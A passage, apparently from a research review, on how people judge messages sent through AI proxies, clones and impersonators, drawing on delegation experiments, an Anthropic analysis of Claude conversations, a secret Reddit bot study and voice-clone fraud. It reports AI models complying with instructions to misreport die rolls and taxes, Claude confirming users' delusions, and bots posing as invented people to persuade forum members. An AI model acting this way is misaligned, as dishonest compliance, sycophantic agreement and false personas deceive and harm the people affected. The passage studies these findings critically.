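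However, participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a language model made them, including every split that favoured the person who had delegated. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest drop was 0.21, for giving away £4. This is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers, so the norm changed, but modestly. The rating for an equal split fell by 0.20, so people evidently objected to more than selfishness, perhaps because they felt a person should make such a decision.

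The second experiment, with 1,505 American adults, used the Ultimatum Game, in which the player who receives an offer can refuse it and leave both with nothing. Participants rated how appropriate it was to refuse. They rated refusing a stingy offer as no more appropriate when it came from a language model than when it came from a person. But they rated refusing a generous offer as more appropriate when it came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17 points for offers of six or more out of ten. When a model refused on a person's behalf, the ratings did not differ significantly from those given when a person refused.

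Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a machine being too generous with its principal's money. But refusing the offer leaves the principal with nothing, so a wish to protect him does not explain refusals well. Participants may instead have seen a surprisingly generous offer from a machine as an error that a decent person would not exploit, or as too good to be true. Suspecting that the offer was too good to be true would be a form of vigilance, but the ratings do not show participants' reasons.

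People also may not act according to a norm. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a human, and less likely to reject high ones. Those participants played repeatedly and made real choices, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou asked about a single imagined round. Niszczota and Antoniou's study is therefore good evidence of the norm but poor evidence of how people will respond to an agent's offer.

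### Profiles and emails that AI may have written

AI proxies also change, improve or generate messages that people send as their own, which is called AI-mediated communication. The recipient then wants to know what the message reveals about the sender.

In three experiments, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) tested whether people trust hosts on the rental site Airbnb less if they believe AI wrote the hosts' profiles. *AI-Mediated Communication* reports that participants trusted these hosts less only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people trusted the hosts about as much when every profile supposedly came from AI as when every profile came from a human.

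This pattern makes sense if people treat the use of AI as a clue to character. Suppose that 10% of hosts are unreliable, and that 60% of unreliable hosts use AI, compared with 30% of reliable ones. The probability that a host who uses AI is unreliable is then

P = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18%

If all hosts use AI, learning that a host uses it doesn't change the probability, which stays at 10%. The replicant effect would therefore be good judgment if unreliable hosts were more likely to use AI, but the experiments did not show that they are. The profiles were also real ones that people had written themselves, so participants who distrusted a supposedly AI-written profile were wrong about who wrote it.

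*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes an experiment with human-written emails: a product inquiry, a party invitation and a message of consolation to someone whose pet had died. The more AI involvement the researchers claimed, the less participants trusted the email. Recipients often interpret the use of AI as laziness or insincerity, according to research cited in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026). People who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

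Some of this distrust has a more charitable explanation. A heartfelt apology is evidence of the sender's character because a cold person would be less likely to write it. If an AI will write one for anybody who asks, the apology is weaker evidence. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea by having participants estimate how likely a warm or a cold person was to send a particular apology or accusation. According to the paper's subtitle, participants thought messages labelled as AI-assisted revealed less about the sender's moral character.

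Discounting a message in this way is different from penalising the sender for using AI. Someone who only discounts will be less impressed by an apology written with AI, but should also think less badly of a person who wrote an accusation with AI than of one who wrote it alone. Someone who penalises will think worse of the sender in both cases.

The size of the penalty varies. The title of *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reports no effect for texts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a large experiment by Li and Yang in which labelling content as AI-generated did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found it. By contrast, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Li and Yang asked about the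 content, whereas the Airbnb and email experiments asked about the person behind it. An AI label may therefore harm a sender's reputation more than a claim's credibility.

### AI clones and colleagues' twins

A proxy can also imitate a particular person. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI clones that would chat, post or turn down invitations in their name. Eighteen participants also talked for five minutes with a chatbot that imitated a friend, which the researchers had built with GPT-4 and the friend's messages. These participants knew they were talking to a clone.

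People liked the idea of saving effort with their own clone, but several said they would feel undervalued if a friend's clone kept in touch with them. Some expected to become warier of everyone online, because they could no longer be sure who was writing. This wariness would also affect people who never use a clone.

Participants thought that impressions of a clone would carry over to the real person more strongly if they did not know the person well. We would expect this from the content check, because a close friend can compare what a clone writes with years of conversation and a new contact can't. Participants also said they would rarely mention a clone's strange behaviour to the real person unless the problem was serious and the friendship close. The clones' owners said they would take the blame and sort things out themselves, but they can only do so if somebody tells them about the problem.

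These small interviews were about mostly imaginary products, so they show what people worry about rather than how they would behave. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) is more specific about why recipients might struggle. It discusses "twin agents", which represent an unavailable colleague's knowledge and views at work. Andersson and Elmqvist base their argument on designing such a system, and they have not yet tested it on users.

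Suppose a colleague's AI twin tells Maria that the colleague opposes her proposal, which surprises her. The twin may have incomplete information about him, the language model behind it may have made the answer up or drifted away from his views, or the twin may be right and Maria may not know what he really thinks. She cannot tell from the message alone which explanation is correct.

Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that people cannot learn when a twin is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the colleague's opinions. This seems too strong, since Maria can ask her colleague when he is back, and Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that she would learn from such feedback. But checking every answer would defeat the purpose of the twin, and questioning it may feel like questioning the colleague. If people are as reluctant to raise problems as Liu and colleagues' participants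 expected to be, they will rarely get the feedback they need.

Andersson and Elmqvist propose that a twin should show whether it is passing on something the colleague wrote or inferring what he would think. If it quotes his project brief, Maria can read the brief and judge for herself, which replaces part of the source check with a content check. They also insist that a twin should never impersonate the person it represents, as criminals do when they pose as somebody's relative.

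### What a proxy may reveal

One of Liu and colleagues' participants worried that strangers could question a clone to learn how to manipulate the person it represents. An agent with access to its principal's messages could also reveal too much without anyone trying to trick it. Guo, Xu and colleagues studied which disclosures people consider acceptable in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025).

In one experiment, 169 Americans considered situations in which someone shares private information, such as telling a mutual friend how a survivor of domestic violence is doing. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information it was. For each situation, they accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version said only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine.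 The most revealing one named her, the park where she jogged and the support group she attended. Some participants read that the sender was writing the message, and others that the sender's AI agent was sending it automatically.

Using an agent did not make participants significantly less willing to accept messages overall, but it did make them less tolerant of names and other identifying details. Recipients' acceptance of fully identifying messages fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders shared their own information, and by 13 to 15 points when they shared someone else's. But recipients' acceptance of detailed, non-identifying messages about other people rose by 14 to 16 points.

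People therefore distinguished between kinds of information rather than penalizing everything an agent sent. However, the figures for recipients come from an exploratory analysis, and participants were judging their comfort with imaginary messages, not whether the messages were true. Senders sharing their own information also became less willing to let an agent identify them, but people whose information someone else was sharing showed no significant shift on any version of the message. This is surprising because they would suffer most from a leak, so we might have expected them to be at least as cautious about an agent as the senders were.

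### Whether people cheat more through a machine

Distrust of proxies is more reasonable if people behave worse when they use one. The best evidence that they do is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The table shows how many were completely honest, or asked the machine to be.

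| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 knows exactly what they are doing, whereas turning a dial towards profit doesn't require them to specify how the machine should cheat. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only the most extreme of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers used the size of the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when participants could choose whether to delegate.

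The researchers separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people mostly instruct current assistants. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI one. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. The results were also close in a similar experiment about taxes, where participants wanted 83% of their income declared when the agent was an AI and 85% when it was human.

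The larger difference was in what the agents did. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. About one participant in seven told the AI to cheat fully on the die rolls. At these rates, an AI agent would cheat fully for roughly 13% of principals, and a human agent who complied 40% of the time would do so for about 6%. People therefore have reason to be warier of a report from a machine proxy than from a human one, even though most principals ask neither to cheat.

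The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Compliance also depended on the system's instructions. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, appended to the participant's request. A recipient usually can't see whether a developer has added such a safeguard, or whether the principal gave precise instructions or just a goal.

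In other experiments, people behaved better when they acted through a machine. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which members of a group had to reach a common target or risk a loss. Groups were more successful when their members chose or programmed an agent to play for them.

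Han and colleagues explain this as a form of commitment. People who have to decide in advance how their agent will respond cannot withdraw cooperation in anger when someone else contributes too little. But the gains in the group experiment were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different temptations. Programming an agent in advance can keep a moment's anger from disrupting cooperation. Giving it a vague goal makes it easier to profit from a lie without feeling responsible. The problem is also older than AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to choose those who gave away the least. Maria should therefore judge a proxy by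 what its principal stands to gain and how much he left for the agent to decide, neither of which she can learn from whether a message sounds machine-written.

### A penalty for using AI and vigilance against manipulation

If Maria trusts every message less once she learns that AI was involved, she has adopted a stricter criterion. To protect herself from manipulation, she needs sensitivity, meaning that her trust must fall more when a principal is misleading her than when he is honest. The experiments on labels could not test for this. Godazgar and colleagues assigned their labels without regard to how anyone behaved, and the Airbnb profiles and the emails came from people whatever the label said, so participants who penalised a supposed AI were reacting only to the label.

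Without a label, the penalty can become an advantage. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote a version for each, based on their rating of the issue, their notes or their own paragraph, and they could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI's versions and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

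Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They thought the writers of the AI-assisted versions were more confident, better informed, better educated and richer. They also thought these writers held more extreme opinions, an impression most writers had said they did not want to give. An AI that only polishes a person's words can therefore mislead readers about that person, even if nobody intends it.

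In a follow-up experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to give to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers an average of 1.56p more. The advantage was 0.58p when the AI had hardly changed how a writer came across and 2.49p when it had changed this a lot. Both kinds of paragraph came from the same pool of writers, so a polished paragraph was no reason to expect more money back. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

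*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites research showing that most people cannot reliably tell unlabeled AI-generated text from human writing, and that they often rely on misleading signs such as wordiness or grammatical errors. In experiments on personal messages, which the researchers describe in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, people who were not told about AI tended to assume that a human had written the text, even if they used AI at least every other day.

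The penalty therefore falls mainly on people who admit to using AI and people whose own writing looks AI-generated. Those who use it secretly may gain trust instead. This gives honest users, and not only deceivers, a reason to hide their use of AI. Whether honest users do so depends partly on the customs that develop around disclosure.

None of these experiments varied whether the principal was honest. To test whether recipients are vigilant, researchers could have some principals tell their agents to mislead and others tell them to be truthful, label every agent as AI, and pay recipients for working out whom to trust. Recipients who trusted the truthful principals more would be detecting something about the principals themselves, while recipients who distrusted both groups equally would only be penalising the use of AI.

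## Evidence from real conversations and impersonation cases

Most people in the experiments so far knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers had chosen the topic. Records of ordinary use show what people ask of an AI when nobody has set them a task. But researchers did not control what the AI said in these conversations, so it is often unclear whether users were wrong to believe it.

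### Treating a chatbot as a master

The largest set of records comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They also looked for four conditions that might make such harm more likely, including "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance.

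To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and kept 110,233, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on every measure, following written definitions with examples. It also described what had happened in the relevant conversations. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases the paper attributes to users come from these summaries and are not exact quotations.

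The paper shows the rates of authority projection only in a chart, but Anthropic gives figures in its own summary.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally treats the AI as the expert on a subject | About 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly ranks the AI's judgement above their own | About 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | Submits to the AI as a ruler or a god | About 1 in 3,900 |

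In the severe cases, users called Claude "Master", "Daddy" or "goddess". They asked its permission to eat or sleep, and let it decide about money and relationships. Some users in the moderate group promised to carry out whatever it decided, though many in that group corrected its errors or argued with its advice.

Severe cases oddly outnumber moderate ones, and some of them were probably misclassified. The severe group included role-play and some conversations in which a phrase like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in code. Among the 539 conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for the roles people gave the AI, the second most common pattern was users ordering Claude to call them master, which is the reverse of submission. The researchers acknowledge that the rating model flagged these by mistake.

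The test of the rating model was also too small to show how common severe cases are. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, Opus chose exactly the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. If Opus wrongly labeled one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe authority projection, those errors would make up about 40% of the conversations it labeled severe, and a test on 50 conversations could not detect an error rate that low.

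The mild cases are more common, but they are hardly evidence of poor vigilance. Someone who tells Claude that it is the expert on tax law may be right. If Lange is correct that some AI systems deserve deference on subjects where they have proved reliable, people who check their sources well would sometimes defer to AI in this way.

### False beliefs that users approved of

Sharma and colleagues' evidence on false beliefs is more worrying. In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, they found a severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one typical pattern, a user suspected that relatives or the government were watching them, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user then described a larger conspiracy. Claude seldom invented the idea. It most often agreed with the user, and next most often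 claimed precise knowledge of things it could not know. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

The content check offers little protection here, because a user who suspects a plot will find an answer that confirms it plausible. The user may also count the answer as independent support, although Claude's only evidence was what the user had told it.

The researchers report that users rarely challenged Claude in these conversations, but this is partly a result of how they defined the cases. They instructed the rating model to count a user's objections toward a lower rating, and described severe cases as ones in which the user hardly objects. A conversation in which Claude endorsed a conspiracy theory was therefore less likely to count if the user argued back. To measure vigilance, the researchers would have needed to collect Claude's false statements first and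 then see how many of them users rejected.

The trend over time comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases alone are unlikely to explain it. Users rated more conversations about personal matters as the year went on, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The people giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

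Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written, but it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found in the laboratory that people became warier of a bad adviser only if they learned that it had been wrong. Someone whose message ends a relationship soon learns that the advice was bad, but someone who believes in a conspiracy that doesn't exist may never find out.

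The approval figures need some caution. They cover the three kinds of distortion but not authority projection, and users rated whole conversations rather than individual answers. The definitions may also have inflated the figures, because users who argue with Claude are less likely to be in the flagged group and probably less likely to be pleased. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer.

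Other limits come from relying on transcripts. A user who doubts an answer, closes the window and rings a friend leaves the same record as one who believes it, so the study misses people who doubted silently. It also misses most of what users did afterwards. 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs of an action that went against the user's values, but these figures count only people who mentioned it in the same conversation. Signs of harm were more common among users who treated Claude as an authority, but the study can't establish that this caused the harm, because people in a crisis may be more likely both to submit to an AI and to make decisions they regret.

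Conversations with a severe potential for reality distortion are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them if it behaved like Claude and had similar users.

### Invented people on Reddit

Unlike Claude's users, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview did not know that some of the comments they were arguing with were written by AI. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months on the forum, which had 3.8 million members.

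404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as people including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Each identity gave the bot credibility that its arguments alone would not have had. A counsellor has professional knowledge, a survivor has first-hand experience, and a Black critic of the movement is harder to dismiss as prejudiced. Members of an anonymous forum can't verify these identities, and out of courtesy few would ask someone who says they were assaulted to prove it.

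According to the draft paper described in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas, which record that a comment changed someone's mind. This is a large effect on people who were discussing their own opinions and did not know they were in an experiment. But deltas don't show whether a sound argument or an invented life story changed the person's mind. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to compare the same argument with and without the false identity. Members had also come to the forum to have their views challenged, so they may have been easier to persuade than other people.

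The experiment came to light because the researchers revealed it in an email to the forum's moderators, not because of any member's suspicions. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the study beforehand. Some members may have doubted particular comments but not replied.

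When the moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, they called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands, 404 Media reported. The university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum had a social norm against this kind of deception, and people were ready to enforce it. But they could not punish bots they had not recognised, so the norm did not protect users who had already changed their minds. A propagandist would have had no reason to disclose the bots, as the university team did.

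### Borrowed voices

An impostor who copies a real person starts with whatever trust that person has already earned, while an invented person starts with none. In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

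The display name looked like a government email address, but ASIS International notes that it was not a working one. The account's owner had typed it in, so it was no evidence of who was writing. Voicemail also suited the impostor because recipients could not ask about something only the real Rubio would know, as they could on a live call.

In Lee (2025), *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, an official describes the impersonation attempts as unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The official did not say what gave the impostor away, so we can't tell whether the recipients doubted the voice, the account or the request. The recipients were also unusually well protected, since a foreign minister has staff and official channels for checking whether Rubio really called.

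In a similar case a few weeks earlier, someone who seemed to have obtained the contacts from the personal phone of Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, sent messages to elected officials and business executives. Some of them received calls in a voice that sounded like hers, which AI may have generated. The voice and the contact list suggested that it was Wiles, but the calls did not come from her number. An unfamiliar number is a useful warning only if people don't explain it away, and a new phone is an easy excuse. In Gressel and colleagues' simulated romance scam, nearly all the participants who became suspicious accepted excuses of this kind.

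In a cruder impersonation before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, automated calls in an AI version of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. The message itself was a reason for doubt, because a president seeking re-election has little to gain from keeping voters at home. The other cases offer no such clue, since it is normal for a secretary of state to contact a foreign minister.

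Fraudsters use the same method to steal money. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026) cites frauds in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice, and a $25 million theft by deepfake video call. In a "distress scam", the victim hears what sounds like a family member in a crisis who needs money immediately. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that these scams used to target mainly grandparents, and that criminals now imitate a wider range of relatives and friends.

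In all of these frauds, the victim mistakes who is speaking before making any judgement about honesty or competence. A grandmother who asks herself whether her grandson would cheat her will correctly answer no, but the caller is someone else. Her motivational vigilance may be working well, and the caller defeats it by giving a false name. The caller then rushes her so that she doesn't check, for example by calling her grandson back on the number she already has.

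### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Listeners do badly both at recognising that a voice is artificial and at deciding whose voice it is. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants heard clones of more than 200 speakers. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. If they had no bias toward answering "real" or "AI-generated", the 60% figure corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.5.

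Another study found even less sensitivity. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London cloned voices with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Listeners took the clones for real people 58% of the time and took real people for real 62% of the time, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds*. That is a d' of about 0.1. Listeners also thought the AI voices sounded more dominant than the human ones, and that some AI voices sounded more trustworthy, Queen Mary University of London reports. Both impressions would help a fraudster who poses as a boss or an official.

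Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 clips of the opening lines of scam calls about banks, taxes and prizes. Half the clips were AI-generated, and listeners classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The researchers conclude that people could not tell the voices apart. But results well below 50% suggest that something systematically misled listeners, perhaps because the human speakers were reading a script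 and sounded stiff. The study used only two AI voices and two human ones, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than listeners' general ability. The AI voices also did not imitate anyone in particular.

Older studies found higher accuracy, between about 70% and 80%. They used earlier technology but also differed in other ways, so better clones may not explain the whole decline. A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* put average accuracy for audio at 62%, based on only eight results. The largest experiment so far is Choong's, with 1,768 people and 138 speech systems. It found that age and native language made little difference, and that self-rated computer experts did only about 4 percentage points better than everyone else. Young and technically experienced people are therefore also at risk from voice cloning.

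Participants in these experiments know that some of the voices are fake, whereas a person who answers the phone has no particular reason to wonder. On the other hand, the experiments withhold the best evidence, which is what the caller wants. Suppose that one in 1,000 calls in Maria's sister's voice is a clone, and that Maria can tell a clone from her sister 60% of the time. If a call sounds fake to her, the probability that it is fake is

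P = (0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.4) ≈ 0.15%

She would be right to ignore her impression and carry on chatting. But if the caller wants an urgent transfer of money, and half of all such calls are scams, the probability of a scam is 60% when the voice sounds fake to her and still 40% when it sounds genuine. The request is much stronger evidence than the voice. People who listen for an artificial tone are relying on the weaker clue, and may be reassured when they don't hear one.

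### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers about a million internet crime complaints with total losses of almost $21 billion. For the first time, it has a section on AI. It attributes 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses to cases involving AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

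| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million |
| Business email | Over $30 million |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million |
| Relatives in distress | Over $5 million |

Most of the money lost to AI-assisted fraud went to fake investments, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scams that used AI to impersonate relatives account for less than 1% of the losses. AARP puts older adults' losses at $352 million, about two fifths of the total, although people over 60 are often thought of as the typical victims.

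These figures depend on what victims noticed. According to PPC Land, the FBI counts a case as involving AI only if the person complaining mentions it, and the bureau notes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Victims are less likely to report AI when the imitation is more convincing. If only one victim in five recognised the AI, the true share of complaints would be about 11% rather than the reported 2%. Some victims may also blame AI for a voice that was a good human impression.

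The average loss in an AI case was about $40,000, twice the average for other complaints. AI may make fraud more costly, but the same bias may also explain the difference, because people who lose a lot have more reason to work out how it happened and so to discover that AI was involved.

Many victims never complain. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* corrects for this and puts the losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so the correction seems to account for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing they had dealt with an AI.

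None of these totals measures how often people's defences fail, because we don't know how many attempts the fraudsters made. Someone who hangs up on a caller using a clone of their grandson's voice has little reason to report the call to the FBI. News reports, by contrast, miss the impostors whom nobody suspected. The Rubio and Wiles cases became public because somebody saw through them.

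## Surveys, social norms and the trust of children

Maynard suggests that people may learn to distrust fluent AI as they once learned to distrust advertising. If they are learning this, surveys that repeat the same questions with comparable samples should show people trusting AI answers less or checking them more. People who pass off an AI's words as their own should face visible disapproval, and families and firms should adopt new verification habits. Older children should also judge AI more shrewdly than younger ones, although a difference between ages in a single year could reflect either growing up or belonging to a different generation.

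A fall in trust alone would not be enough evidence of better vigilance, since people might only have adopted a stricter criterion for accepting claims. Better checking would be stronger evidence because it can improve sensitivity, the ability to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### Use and trust over time

The clearest trend in repeated surveys is that people use AI more. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked national samples the same questions in 2025 and in August 2026. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of adults now get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9%. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59% often see AI summaries when they search, up from 45%. Eddy notes that summaries may have become more common or people may have become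 better at noticing them.

Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette reports that in the same survey, use stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. The American result is compatible with Pew's figures if most of the new American users get news from chatbots less than once a week.

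In the United States, use of AI has risen but optimism about it has not. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. McClain's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Yet 72% of adults under 30 read AI search summaries, compared with 60% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). In Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, too, a general dislike of AI did little to reduce its influence. But pessimism about AI is also different from doubt about its answers, since someone who fears losing their job to AI may fear it because the answers are good.

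A few survey questions asked in more than one year come closer to measuring trust, and they suggest growing caution about particular uses of AI. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), repeating questions from 2024. The share comfortable with news made entirely by humans rose by four percentage points to 62%, while only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The institute disregards changes of two points or less, so the rise is probably real but small. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young American adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients. But *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, with more worry in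 Western ones.

How much people say they trust AI depends heavily on who is asked and what they are asked about. Pew Research Center asked Americans about AI search summaries in 2025, and Search Engine Journal reports the US results of a YouGov survey in 19 markets.

| What people were asked about | Who answered | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots | Everyone, worldwide | 20% |
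| | Chatbot users | 44% |
| | Non-users | 17% |
| AI answers in search results | People in six countries who had seen them | 50% |
| AI summaries in search results | Americans who had seen them | 53% (6% "a lot") |
| Information from an AI assistant | Americans who search online | 28% |
| Information from a search engine | Americans who search online | 70% |

People seem to trust AI more when it appears inside a search engine than when it stands alone, which would fit Bailey's argument that AI gains credibility from familiar tools. But the questions about search went only to people who had seen the AI's answers, and the surveys covered different countries and used different wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

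The gap between users and non-users can also change without anyone changing their mind. In a group of 100 people with 10 users, the worldwide figures imply that about four users and 15 non-users trust chatbots for news. If ten of those trusting non-users start using chatbots, about 14 of the 20 users will trust them, raising trust among users from 44% to about 72%. If ten non-users who distrust chatbots start instead, trust among users will halve. To find out whether experience makes people warier, researchers need to follow the same people as they begin to use AI.

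### Checking, and what people can report about it

In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. Many said they verified answers about health or politics in particular, where a mistake could harm them most.

Chatbot users may be more diligent still. In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or roughly four in ten of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. But a third of those who used chatbots for news asked the chatbot itself how reliable a source was. This adds a check, but its value depends on the system they are trying to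 check.

These are self-reports, and the institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. Ding and colleagues recorded what participants did and found that they looked at the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Ding's participants had less at stake than someone reading about an illness or an election. Even readers who open a link still have to notice whether the page supports the answer.

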